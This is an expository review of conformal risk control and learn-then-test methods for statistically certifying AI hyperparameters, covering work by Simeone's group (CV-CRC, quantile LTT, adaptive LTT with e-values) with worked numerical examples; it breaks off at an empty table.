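# Osvaldo Simeone's work on conformal risk control and learn-then-test hyperparameter selection

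## Background: conformal risk control and learn-then-test before 2024

Osvaldo Simeone is Professor of Information Engineering at Northeastern University London, which he joined after eight years at King's College London, according to Northeastern's page *Osvaldo Simeone*. His group develops statistical methods that certify an AI system's settings before anyone relies on the system.

Training leaves some settings of such a system, called hyperparameters, for engineers to choose. A classifier needs a confidence threshold below which it defers to a person. A language model needs a temperature, which governs how varied its wording is, and the scheduler in a mobile network needs weights for queue length, waiting time and fairness. Engineers usually test each candidate setting on calibration data, which are examples kept out of training, and choose the one with the best score.

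A loss grades a single outcome, usually from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, and the risk of a setting is its average loss over all the data the system could meet. The engineer can't observe the risk, so that score is only the empirical risk, the average loss over a finite sample. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) stress that reliability is a property of the deployed system and the distribution behind its data, and that a finite dataset can only provide evidence about it. Choosing the best of many scores weakens that evidence, because the winning setting often did well by chance on that particular sample. Simeone and his co-authors later measured this effect.

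Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-authors published learn-then-test in 2021 and conformal risk control in 2022, and Simeone's group later extended both methods. This line of work draws on an older idea, conformal prediction. By the end of 2022, Simeone's group had applied conformal prediction to AI models for radio systems in *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2022).

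### From conformal prediction to conformal risk control

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of possible answers, called a prediction set, that contains the true answer with a probability 1 − α chosen by the user. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain it with an image classifier and about 500 labelled images that were not used to train it. For each image, the user computes a score equal to one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, so a high score means a bad mistake. The user then finds the threshold that roughly a fraction 1 − α of the scores do not exceed (with a small upward correction for the finite sample) and, for a new image, returns every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

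The resulting set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α for any classifier and any distribution of images. With a poor classifier, the guarantee still holds, but the sets are too large to be useful. The argument requires only that the examples be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with independent draws from the same distribution. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it rarely lands near the top.

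Coverage of this kind treats every miss alike, and for many tasks that is too crude. Software that outlines a tumour in a scan returns a set of pixels, and a set that omits 1% of the tumour is a much smaller failure than one that omits half. Conformal risk control (CRC), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, bounds the expected value of any bounded loss that never rises as the set grows. In the tumour example the loss is the fraction of tumour pixels outside the set. A threshold λ governs the size of the set, with larger values giving larger sets, and the rule is to take the smallest λ at which

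(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i, B is the largest possible loss, and α is the target level, the highest risk the user will accept. If no threshold qualifies, the user takes the largest one.

With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the condition becomes (total loss + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, so the 99 losses can add up to at most 9. Their average can therefore be at most 0.091, slightly below the target of 0.1. The gap shrinks with more data, and with 1,000 examples the permitted average is 0.0991.

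The extra B stands in for the loss on the future example, which the user does not know and so sets to its maximum. Suppose the user did know all n + 1 losses and chose the smallest threshold at which their average was at most α. That choice treats the examples symmetrically, so under exchangeability the future example is equally likely to be any of them, and its expected loss is at most α. The actual rule replaces the future loss with B, which is at least as large, so the resulting threshold is at least as large as in the case where all losses are known. Since the loss never rises with the threshold, the expected loss is still at most α. The proof also assumes a mild continuity condition and that the loss on every example is at most α at the largest threshold. Conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the true value and 0 otherwise.

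The bound is also tight when the examples are independent and their losses do not tend to jump at the same threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is then at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which puts it between 0.08 and 0.10 in the worked example. They tested the rule on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for checking, with a target of 0.1 for the missed fraction. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed fraction averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114.

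The guarantee requires the loss to be monotonic, meaning that it never rises as the set grows. Many useful losses are not monotonic. The share of wrong labels in a returned set, for instance, can rise or fall as labels are added. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, because an unsafe threshold can pass by chance. Suppose that 100 thresholds each have a true risk of 0.15, with losses of 0 or 1 that are independent across thresholds, and that only a final, larger threshold is safe. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, a threshold passes if its total loss is 9 or less, and each unsafe one has about a 6% chance of this. At least one of the 100 will almost certainly pass, so the expected loss is close to 0.15.

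Two papers from 2026 relax the requirement that the loss be monotone in the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) considers a grid of m thresholds, the last of which has a risk of at most α. It shows that, with n calibration examples, the expected loss exceeds α by at most a term of order √(log m / n). With 100 thresholds, the excess is at most 0.056 for 1,000 calibration examples and 0.018 for 10,000. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the original proof uses monotonicity only to make the choice of threshold stable, so that leaving one example out does not raise the risk. Other sufficiently stable selection rules can therefore have similar guarantees, with looser bounds for less stable rules.

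### Learn-then-test

Learn-then-test (LTT) avoided the restriction from the start. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test. The user starts with a trained model, n independent calibration examples, and a finite list of K candidates, which may come from any search method. The user first computes each candidate's empirical risk.

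The second step turns each empirical risk into a p-value for the hypothesis that the setting is unreliable, meaning that its true risk exceeds α. The burden of proof thus falls on the setting. A p-value is a measure of evidence that falls below any level u with probability at most u when the tested hypothesis is true, so a small one is hard to reconcile with an unreliable setting. For losses between 0 and 1, the simplest choice is

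p = exp(−2n(α − empirical risk)²),

with p = 1 when the empirical risk exceeds α. It follows from Hoeffding's inequality, by which an average of n independent losses falls a distance t or more below its true mean with probability at most exp(−2nt²).

The third step corrects for the number of candidates, K. The user sets a failure probability δ, the maximum acceptable chance of certifying any unreliable setting. Testing every candidate at level δ can exceed this limit. Farzaneh and Simeone calculate that 50 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false positive, produce at least one false positive with a probability of about 39.5%. The Bonferroni correction therefore certifies a setting only if its p-value is at most δ/K. Each unreliable setting then passes with probability at most δ/K, and there are at most K of them, so the probability that any of them passes is at most δ. This bound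 holds even when the p-values depend on one another, as they do here because all candidates share the same calibration data.

In the last step, the user picks a setting from the certified set. The choice can be based on any criterion, such as accuracy or cost, and can reuse the same calibration data, because the guarantee covers all the certified settings at once. If the set is empty, the method offers no setting with a guarantee.

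With n = 1,000, α = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and K = 10, a setting passes if its p-value is at most 0.01. A setting with an empirical risk of 0.15 has p = exp(−5) ≈ 0.007 and passes. One with an empirical risk of 0.16 has p = exp(−3.2) ≈ 0.041 and fails. Its true risk may still be at most 0.2, but 1,000 examples are too few to establish that with this test. The highest empirical risk that passes is about 0.152. Testing 100 candidates instead of 10 would lower this threshold only to 0.141, while using 4,000 examples instead of 1,000 would raise it to 0.176.

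A sharper p-value helps as well. Hoeffding's inequality in this simple form uses only the range of the loss, and it ignores the fact that a loss between 0 and 1 with a low average cannot vary very much. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tighter construction, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which for the setting at 0.16 comes out at 0.005 or so at most. That setting would then pass. (Simeone's group later replaced p-values with e-values, a kind of evidence that suits data arriving in stages.)

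The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability that the certified set contains at least one unreliable setting. Fixed sequence testing is an alternative that controls the FWER without dividing δ among the candidates. The user ranks the candidates from most to least promising before looking at the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. A false certification can happen only if the first unreliable setting in the ranking passes, which has probability at most δ. The guarantee holds even if the ranking is bad, but testing may then stop before it reaches the good settings.

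A more lenient target is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected fraction of unreliable settings in the certified set. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kδ/K, and certifies the k settings with the smallest p-values. It controls the FDR when the p-values are independent. For arbitrary dependence, the user must first divide δ by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 2.9 for ten candidates. If the user then picks one setting at random from the certified set, it is unreliable with probability at most δ, but a setting picked for its accuracy or low cost might be unreliable every time.

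Angelopoulos and colleagues tried LTT on problems that the original form of CRC could not handle. In one, an image classifier had two thresholds, one for flagging unfamiliar inputs and one for the size of the prediction set. The user wanted at most 5% false alarms and at most 1% missed labels among the images that were not flagged. With δ = 0.1 and a testing order that suited the problem, the procedure broke a limit in 10% of the data splits, which is the rate δ permits. The Bonferroni correction usually breaks a limit much less often than δ permits, so it discards settings that it could have kept.

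### How the two guarantees differ

CRC bounds the expected loss, averaged over both the calibration data and the future example, so a team that calibrates once may draw a poor calibration set. For conformal prediction with continuous scores, the distribution of true coverage across calibration sets is known exactly. Angelopoulos and Bates show that at α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, true coverage typically lies between 0.88 and 0.92. With n = 99, the same formula implies that about 46% of calibration sets lead to a miss rate above the 10% target. The guarantee still holds because the miss rate averaged over all calibration sets is at most 10%.

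Under FWER control, the set that LTT certifies contains any setting with a risk above α in at most a fraction δ of calibration draws. The theorem does not limit how far above α the risk can be in those draws. LTT does not require a monotonic loss or candidates that lie along a line, so the candidates can be prompt templates or vectors of weights. Its guarantee is stronger than CRC's, but it requires a lower empirical risk. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.2, CRC accepts a threshold whose empirical risk is as high as 0.199, while the limit for LTT with ten candidates and the simple p-value is 0.152.

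The LTT guarantee is usually more natural for a safety case because it concerns the single configuration that a team will deploy. But both guarantees are averages over the population. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of prediction sets that reach 90% coverage by always including the truth for one group of people and never for another. Both guarantees also require labelled calibration data that were not used in training and that resemble the data the system will process in use. Such data are hard to set aside when labelled examples are scarce.

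## Cross-validation conformal risk control (January 2024)

To use CRC, a hospital with 100 labelled scans must divide them between training and calibration. If it trains on 50, the model may be poor and need large prediction sets to meet the target. If it trains on 90, only 10 scans remain for calibration, and the extra B in the CRC rule uses up nearly all the permitted loss.

*Cross-Validation Conformal Risk Control* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to use every example for both training and calibration. The method, CV-CRC, builds on cross-validation, which trains a model several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and tests each trained model on the part left out.

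### How the method works

The user divides N examples into K equal parts, called folds, and trains K models, each on all the folds but one. A score measures how badly a possible answer fits a model's prediction, for instance by the distance between the two. At a threshold λ, each model admits every answer with a score of at most λ. The user computes the loss on each example with the one model that did not train on it, averages these losses within each fold, and takes the smallest λ at which

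(sum of the K fold averages + B) / (K + 1) ≤ α.

B, again the largest possible loss, represents a dummy fold on which every prediction fails completely. For a new input, the prediction set is the union of the answers that each of the K models admits at this threshold.

The dummy fold also sets a minimum number of folds. If the lowest possible loss is 0, the left side of the condition is at least B/(K + 1), so K must be at least B/α − 1. With B = 1 and α = 0.1, this means at least 9 folds, and with exactly 9 the condition holds only if the loss on the real data is 0. A larger K reduces the effect of the dummy fold. The table shows the two rules applied to 100 examples with the same B and α.

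| Method | Models to train | Training examples per model | Highest average held-out loss the rule accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC, half the data for calibration | 1 | 50 | 0.082 |
| CV-CRC, 10 folds | 10 | 90 | 0.010 |
| CV-CRC, 20 folds | 20 | 95 | 0.055 |
| CV-CRC, 100 folds | 100 | 99 | 0.091 |

With 20 folds, CV-CRC requires a lower held-out loss than CRC with an even split, because the dummy makes up 1/21 of its average instead of 1/51. Any reduction in set size must therefore come from the models, which train on 95 examples instead of 50.

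### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the expected loss on a new example by α. As in CRC, the loss must be bounded and monotonic and the examples must be exchangeable, but here the exchangeable examples must include the training examples. The theorem also requires enough folds and a training procedure whose result does not depend on the order of the examples.

The proof uses an imaginary extra fold of N/K test examples, one of which is the new example. For every pair of folds among the K + 1, there is a hypothetical model trained on all the others. Each example then has K models trained without it, one for each fold that could be left out along with its own. Each example's loss is defined as the smallest of its losses under these K models, and λ* is the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all K + 1 folds is at most α. This definition treats the test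 fold like any other, so by exchangeability every fold has the same expected loss at λ*, which is at most α.

The user can't compute λ*, but the threshold from the actual rule is never smaller than λ*. For a real fold, the rule uses the model that leaves out that fold and the test fold. This is one of the K models in the minimum, so its loss is at least as large as the minimum. For the test fold, the rule substitutes B, which is at least as large as any loss there. The rule's average is therefore at least as large as the one that defines λ* at every threshold, so bringing it down to α requires a threshold of at least λ*.

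The last step is the reason for taking a union. For the new example, the K models in the minimum are the ones the user has trained. The union contains each model's set, so its loss is no larger than the smallest of the K losses. Raising the threshold from λ* to the actual value cannot increase that loss, so the expected loss is at most α.

### What the user gives up

CV-CRC requires training K models and running every new input through all of them. This is practical for a small regression model but rarely for a large neural network. Simeone's later work on LTT avoids the problem by choosing among configurations that are already trained.

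The order condition rules out some common training methods. Cohen and colleagues point out that full gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step, satisfies the condition. Training on small batches in a fixed sequence generally does not. CRC has no such condition because it treats the model as fixed.

CV-CRC's guarantee is also weaker than CRC's in one respect. CRC's bound holds for any fixed training set, and only the calibration data and the new example need to be exchangeable. A team can therefore download a model trained on unrelated data and calibrate it on its own examples. CV-CRC's bound also averages over the training data, so those data must be exchangeable with the new example too. An unlucky dataset can produce K poor models and a threshold that is too low for them, since the theorem only bounds the average risk across datasets by α.

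Cross-validating in the usual way and then deploying a single model trained on all the data would take less computation. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) show in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* why this has no general guarantee. They examine the jackknife, which measures the errors of models each trained with one example left out, and uses those errors to set a margin around the full model's prediction. If the full model is less accurate than the others, the margin is too narrow. They construct a case in which the resulting intervals never contain the true value. In a less contrived simulation, with least-squares regression on 100 examples with 100 input variables, the intervals contained it only about half the time, against a target of 90%.

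### The two experiments

Cohen and colleagues compared CV-CRC with CRC on two problems with synthetic data. The first was a regression with 50 input variables and 30 outputs. Each method returned an interval for each output, and the loss was the fraction of the 30 true values that fell outside their intervals. Ordinary conformal prediction can't control a loss of this kind. The target loss was 0.1, and the results were averages over 50 simulations with 200 test examples each.

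Both methods met the target. CV-CRC produced shorter intervals on average, and its advantage was most visible when data were scarce. Simeone and his coauthors judged 20 folds a good compromise between interval length and the computation needed for training.

The choice of model may have increased the gain. Least squares, which they used here, becomes unstable when the number of training examples is close to the number of inputs. In simulations by Barber and colleagues, a method that trained on half of 100 examples produced much wider intervals when there were about 50 inputs. A split that leaves about 50 examples for training is therefore close to the worst case for a regression with 50 inputs. The gain could be smaller for models that deteriorate more gradually.

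The second experiment used event times generated by a Hawkes process, a random process in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, as with aftershocks. A recurrent neural network was given 60 events and predicted the times of the next six, using its earlier predictions as inputs for later ones. Because errors accumulate, each prediction interval was 1.2 times as wide as the one before, which made the sixth about 2.5 times as wide as the first. The target risk was 1/6, or one missed event in six on average.

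This experiment used as many folds as examples, so each model was trained with one sequence left out. Over 200 simulations with 1,000 test sequences each, both methods kept the loss below the target, and CV-CRC again gave shorter intervals on average. The experiment shows that the approach can work with a neural network, though it requires one training run per example. The paper has no test on real data, where the examples may not be exchangeable.

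### The cost of combining models

The proof relies on taking the union, but this often makes the sets larger than necessary. Suppose that each model returns an interval of length 2, and that the models' predictions for some input are spread evenly between 9 and 11. The union then runs from 8 to 12, twice the length of any single interval. The calibration step does not account for this extra width because it tests each example with only one model. The true risk can therefore be well below α, especially when the models disagree.

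The same problem was already known in a simpler setting. When the loss records only whether the set misses the true value and each fold holds one example, CV-CRC becomes essentially the jackknife-minmax of Barber and colleagues. That method takes the range from the lowest to the highest prediction of the leave-one-out models and widens it on both sides by a margin based on their held-out errors. The resulting interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, but Barber and colleagues call the method generally too conservative. In their tests on three real datasets (crime rates, blog comments and the use of medical services), with 200 training examples and three types of model, its coverage was usually above the 90% target.

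Their preferred method, the jackknife+, pairs each model's prediction for the new input with that model's own held-out error. Adding and subtracting the error gives an upper and a lower limit for each left-out example. The upper end of the final interval is the value that about a fraction 1 − α of the upper limits do not exceed, and the lower end is found in the same way from the lower limits. A single outlying model can therefore no longer stretch the interval on its own. In the experiments, the jackknife+ intervals had close to 90% coverage and were shorter than those of the minmax version.

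The worst-case guarantee, however, falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. The proof compares each pair of examples using a model trained on neither, and the example with the larger error wins. An example is called strange if it wins at least (1 − α)(n + 1) comparisons. The interval can miss the new value only if the new example is strange. Each strange example loses fewer than α(n + 1) comparisons, and every comparison between two strange examples has a loser, so counting these comparisons shows that there are fewer than 2α(n + 1) strange examples. By exchangeability, the new example is one of them with probability at most 2α.

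Barber and colleagues also prove that the factor of 2 can't be removed without further assumptions. If leaving out one example barely changes the predictions, coverage is close to 1 − α. With K folds, the worst-case bound is slightly lower than 1 − 2α. For 100 examples, 20 folds and α = 0.1, it is about 76%, whereas the theorem for CV-CRC gives 90%.

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the minmax construction with the jackknife+ to obtain smaller sets. This is not straightforward, because the tournament compares examples using a single number for each, its error. A loss such as the missed fraction of a tumour instead varies with the threshold, and the loss curves of two examples can cross. A version for general losses would probably also have a weaker worst-case bound, perhaps 2α instead of α.

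Later work does not seem to have supplied a version of CRC based on the jackknife+. In their 2026 review of extensions to CRC, Aldirawi and colleagues list the cross-validation method and a "full" version, but not this one. Full conformal methods also use all the data, but they generally retrain the model for every new input and every candidate answer. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) aims to reduce conservatism in a different way, by finding and using the part of the permitted risk that a valid rule leaves over. Its setting is ordinary CRC, with one family of prediction sets, so it does not directly address the union over models.

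### Losses that are not monotonic

Like CRC, CV-CRC requires a monotonic loss. Several workarounds now exist for CRC itself. The oldest, from the original paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, replaces the loss at each threshold with its highest value at that threshold or any larger one. The modified loss is monotonic, so the guarantee holds exactly, but the rule becomes very cautious if the original loss rises again at large thresholds.

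Aldirawi and colleagues keep the loss unchanged and lower the target by the error term in their theorem, which restores the exact bound if the risk at the largest threshold is below the lowered target. They also prove that, for the CRC rule, no analysis can improve the rate at which this error term shrinks with more data. Their object detection test used 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a loss that penalised both missed objects and surplus detections, with a target of 0.33. Ordinary CRC returned an average of 5.1 detections per image, and its risk exceeded the target in about 48% of the data splits. This is compatible with CRC's guarantee because the average risk stayed close to 0.33. The worst-value method exceeded the target in only about 2% of splits but returned 12.6 detections per image, while lowering the target reduced these figures to about 1% and 8.7. By their formula,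 the lowered target was about 0.29, but the measured risk at the largest threshold was about 0.32, so the exact guarantee probably did not apply here.

The correction can be much smaller when the choice of threshold is stable. Angelopoulos measures this stability with a number β, which limits how much the average loss on an example rises when the user chooses the threshold without that example. The user can estimate β by resampling the calibration data, then subtract the estimate from α. With 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a classifier that could decline to answer, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy on the answered images was just below the intended 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. However, the estimate itself has no proven guarantee, so the result is less secure than a bound with a known β.

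These methods do not carry over directly to CV-CRC because they repair only the choice of threshold, and the CV-CRC proof also uses monotonicity to show that the union of K sets has a loss no larger than that of any one of them. This fails for a loss such as the share of wrong labels in the set, because one bad model can add many wrong labels to the union. Angelopoulos's theorem is general enough that it might cover training and calibration as a single procedure, without a union, but someone would first have to bound the stability of the training.

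## Quantile and adaptive learn-then-test (2024–2025)

Later in 2024, after CV-CRC, Simeone's group extended LTT in two ways. Quantile LTT changes what the user can require of a setting, and adaptive LTT changes how the testing proceeds.

### Quantile learn-then-test

The usual form of LTT bounds an average, which can hide infrequent bad outcomes. Suppose a network scheduler has a delay of 4 ms in 17 out of 20 runs and 40 ms in the other three. Its mean delay is 9.4 ms, which meets a 10 ms target despite the three slow runs. Farzaneh, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Quantile Learn-Then-Test*, point out that network operators usually need delays to stay within a limit for a large enough share of users or of the time.

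Their method uses a quantile of the loss instead of its mean. The user chooses a fraction q, and the (1 − q)-quantile is the smallest value r such that the loss is at most r with probability at least 1 − q. A setting is reliable if this quantile is at most α. With q = 0.1, the loss must be at most α in at least 90% of runs.

LTT then requires a p-value for the hypothesis that the quantile exceeds α, and this can be computed from a confidence bound. Let U(u) be an upper bound, computed from the calibration losses, that falls below the true quantile with probability at most u. U(u) decreases as u increases, and the p-value is the smallest u at which U(u) is at most α. This p-value is valid because, if the true quantile is above α, the p-value can be u or less only if U(u) is below the true quantile, which happens with probability at most u. The rest of LTT stays the same.

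A simple count illustrates the idea, although Farzaneh and colleagues use a different formula. Suppose that 3 of 100 calibration losses exceed the limit and q = 0.1. If the setting were unreliable, each loss would exceed the limit with probability above 0.1. By the binomial formula, the chance of three or fewer such losses would be at most about 0.008, which is the p-value. A single candidate would pass easily at δ = 0.1. With 256 candidates, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of about 0.0004, so a setting would pass only if at most one of its 100 losses exceeded the limit.

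The count also shows that a requirement on one quantile is a requirement on an average. If the user scores each run 1 when it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, and sets the target to q, the original LTT gives the same guarantee. Inverting a confidence bound is more general because it also works for summaries of the loss that do not reduce to an average this way.

Farzaneh and colleagues use a bound by Steven Howard and Aaditya Ramdas that was designed for data arriving in sequence and holds at every sample size at once. LTT with a fixed dataset does not need this property, which increases the number of calibration runs required. With 256 candidates, q = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the printed formula needs at least about 440 runs to certify any setting, even if every run stays within the limit, while the binomial count needs 75.

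### The scheduling experiment

Farzaneh and colleagues tested quantile LTT in a wireless network simulator from Nokia. A base station shared 25 blocks of radio capacity among 32 moving users in 10-second episodes. The loss was the average packet delay over an episode for users in the most demanding service class, with a limit of 10 ms and δ = 0.1. Multiplying each of the scheduler's four recommended weights by 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 gave 256 candidates.

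Both LTT and quantile LTT used 100 episodes for calibration and the Bonferroni correction. From each certified set, the researchers then picked the setting with the fewest packets that missed their service requirements on the calibration data. In one run with q = 0.1, both settings had a mean delay below 10 ms on 100 test episodes, but the 0.9-quantile of delay was 10.77 ms for LTT and below 10 ms for quantile LTT. Over repeated draws of the calibration data, quantile LTT kept the delay quantile below 10 ms for both q = 0.2 and q = 0.1, while the quantile under LTT often exceeded 10 ms, especially at q = 0.1.

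LTT's guarantee covers only the mean, so this is not a failure of LTT. The experiment shows that the choice of requirement matters in a realistic scheduling problem. It is weaker evidence for the particular bound, because it used 100 episodes and the printed formula needs about 440. The implementation probably differed from the formula.

The guarantee also applies to episodes, not individual packets, so an episode with an average delay of 9 ms counts as a success even if many of its packets arrive late. And the quantile doesn't limit delays in the worst 10% of episodes.

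Quantile risk control, introduced by Jake Snell and colleagues in 2022, already took account of the size of the worst losses. It bounds the whole distribution of losses and uses that bound to control quantiles or the average of the worst losses. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that such bounds can be very conservative. In one test, a classifier had to list the objects in a photograph while keeping the average share of objects missed in the worst cases below a limit. With 200 calibration images and the older bounds, it met the limit in all 1,000 repetitions but returned about 7 or 8 labels per image. With a tighter method, it returned 3.3 labels per image and met the limit in 96% of repetitions. The paper's main comparison covered averages over parts of the tail, so it bears only indirectly on quantile LTT. Its method also needs a monotonic loss.

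### Why repeated looks invalidate a p-value

In both forms of LTT described so far, the user must decide in advance which settings to test and on how many examples. *Adaptive Learn-Then-Test* (2025), a blog post from KCLIP, Simeone's laboratory at King's, explains that this is a serious limitation when each test requires, for example, running a robot or paying for a call to a language model. After a few dozen tests, some settings may look hopeless, and the user would like to drop them and concentrate on the others. The user would also like to stop as soon as there are enough good settings.

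Ordinary p-values do not allow this, because their guarantee holds only at a sample size fixed beforehand. A team that recalculates the p-value after every example and stops at the first success gives the setting many chances to pass by luck. For a standard test of a normal mean at the 5% level, checking at five evenly spaced points raises the probability of a false positive to about 14%. Farzaneh and Simeone note that this probability tends to one if the checks continue indefinitely, though strictly this applies to a setting whose risk is exactly at the limit. Using early results to decide which candidates get more data causes the same problem, because the sample sizes then also depend on luck.

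### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

In *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Zecchin, Park and Simeone solve this by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose mean is at most 1 when the tested hypothesis is true. The hypothesis here is again that the setting is unreliable, so a large e-value is evidence that it is reliable.

One can picture a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the setting is reliable. Each test multiplies this wealth by

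1 + μ(α − loss),

where μ governs the size of the bet. A loss below α increases the wealth, and a loss above α reduces it. The bettor must keep μ between 0 and 1/(1 − α), so that even a loss of 1 cannot make the wealth negative. The running wealth is an e-process, a sequence that gives a valid e-value whenever testing stops.

If the setting is unreliable, its true risk R is above α, so the expected multiplier, 1 + μ(α − R), is less than 1. This holds at every test, regardless of earlier results. The bettor can use those results to choose μ, provided each bet comes before the loss it applies to. The mean wealth therefore cannot rise above its starting value of 1 under any stopping rule.

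Suppose the bettor stops when their wealth reaches 100. For an unreliable setting, the probability of this happening is at most 1%, because otherwise the mean wealth on stopping would exceed 1, which is impossible. In general, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/u for such a setting is at most u, which is Ville's inequality. One divided by the highest wealth so far is therefore a p-value that remains valid however often the team checks the results.

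With α = 0.2, μ = 1, ten candidates and δ = 0.1, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.01, so a setting's wealth must reach 100. A loss of 0 multiplies the wealth by 1.2, so 25 such losses in a row bring it to about 95, and the 26th brings it to about 114. A loss of 1 multiplies the wealth by 0.2, and recovering from it takes nine losses of 0.

### Choosing what to test and when to stop

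Adaptive LTT keeps a separate wealth for each candidate. In each round, the user selects one or more candidates, tests them on fresh data and updates only their wealth. The user then works out which candidates have passed. Testing ends when the certified set reaches a chosen size or the budget runs out.

Zecchin and colleagues select candidates with an ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε, the user tests the uncertified candidate with the greatest wealth. Otherwise, the user tests a random uncertified candidate, so that a good candidate that did poorly in early tests by chance can be tested again. The guarantee holds for any selection rule based on past results, so a bad rule wastes tests but does not make the certificates less reliable.

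To control the FWER with the Bonferroni correction, the user certifies every candidate whose wealth has ever reached K/δ, where K is the number of candidates. To control the FDR, the user finds the largest k for which at least k candidates have a current wealth of K/(kδ) or more, and certifies the k wealthiest. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.1, a candidate needs a wealth of 200 to be certified alone, but the FDR rule can certify ten candidates together with a wealth of 20 each.

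The FDR is the expected value of the fraction of passing settings that are unreliable. When k of the K settings pass, each unreliable one among them adds 1/k to that fraction. Its wealth must be at least K/(kδ) to pass, so 1/k is at most δ/K times its wealth. An unreliable setting's wealth has a mean of at most 1, so each adds at most δ/K on average, and the FDR is at most δ. This does not require independence between candidates, so they can share test data without the correction required for dependent p-values.

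In a simulated wireless network with 75 candidate settings, Zecchin and colleagues picked the certified setting with the best combination of energy use and delay. FDR control gives no guarantee for a setting picked this way. The picked setting was unreliable much less often than δ = 0.1 would permit, but this was observed in only one system.

### Two experiments

The first experiment used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on recorded data without letting it act. Performance estimates from such data can be wrong, so engineers also need to test the policy in operation, where mistakes can cause harm. Zecchin and colleagues trained 20 policies for a simulated running robot, varying how closely each one had to imitate the recorded behaviour. A policy was reliable if its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded α = 0.57. Because α is a minimum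 here, the bets gain when the reward is above α instead of below it.

With δ = 0.1 and a budget of 5,000 rounds, the share of reliable policies found grew as ε fell to 0.25, the lowest value tested. It rose from 0.32 to 0.85 under FWER control and from 0.40 to 0.85 under FDR control. LTT gave no results until the last round, when its share equalled that of adaptive LTT with purely random selection. Random selection spreads the budget evenly, at about 250 rounds per policy, and keeps testing policies that have already passed.

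The researchers also tried a stricter requirement, that the reward reach 0.57 in about 90% of episodes. Adaptive LTT found up to 75% of the policies that met it, and LTT found none.

In the second experiment, the candidates were instructions written by Llama 3.3 70B for the smaller Llama 3 8B to follow on tasks from a public collection. An instruction was reliable if its error rate was at most α = 0.2, and δ was again 0.1. The paper does not give the number of candidates. On average over ten tasks, adaptive LTT with ε = 0.25 found half of the reliable instructions in the first 1,000 rounds, while random selection found less than 10%. By the end of testing, LTT had found less than half as many as adaptive LTT, and for many tasks it had certified none.

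A larger certified set gives the user more choice. With a limit of 2,000 rounds, Zecchin and colleagues picked the shortest certified instruction, because shorter prompts take less computation to process. Adaptive LTT gave shorter instructions than LTT at every accuracy target. For individual tasks, however, they counted an empty set as if it had returned the longest candidate, so empty sets may explain part of LTT's disadvantage on those tasks.

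In the robot experiment, the LTT baseline selected policies at random and computed its p-values from the same e-processes as adaptive LTT. The comparison is a fair test of adaptive selection, but it does not show that adaptive LTT would beat LTT with the sharper p-values designed for a fixed sample.

Farzaneh and Simeone later applied adaptive LTT to the Nokia scheduling problem, with 20 candidates, a budget of 2,000 rounds and 200 repetitions. With ε = 0.25, adaptive LTT reached half of LTT's final share of reliable settings after about 150 rounds under FDR control and 335 under FWER control.

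The bounded loss in that test can also hide long delays. The betting formula needs losses between 0 and 1, so the test counted any episode's delay above 20 ms as 20 ms. Suppose a scheduler has a delay of 5 ms in 90% of episodes and 100 ms in the rest. Its true mean delay is 14.5 ms, but its capped mean is 6.5 ms, so it could pass a test meant to enforce a mean of 10 ms. The cap would not affect a requirement that 90% or 95% of episodes stay below 10 ms.

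### What adaptivity costs

E-values generally have less power than p-values designed for a fixed sample, so they are less likely to certify a reliable setting. Suppose a setting makes 9 errors in 90 tests, with α = 0.2 and ten candidates. An exact binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.009, and the setting passes. Even with the best constant μ for an error rate of 10%, its wealth after 90 tests is only about 27, far below the 100 needed to pass. Ordinary LTT may therefore certify more settings if a team already has all its calibration data and gains nothing by stopping early. Adaptive LTT is most useful when each test is expensive and the candidates differ enough for early results to be informative.

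The choice of μ also affects power, because wealth grows slowly when the bet is small and drops sharply after each error when the bet is large. The table gives the approximate average number of tests that a reliable setting needs to reach a wealth of 100 when α = 0.2 and each loss is 0 or 1.

| True error rate | Tests needed with μ = 1 | Best constant μ | Tests needed with the best μ |
|---|---|---|---|
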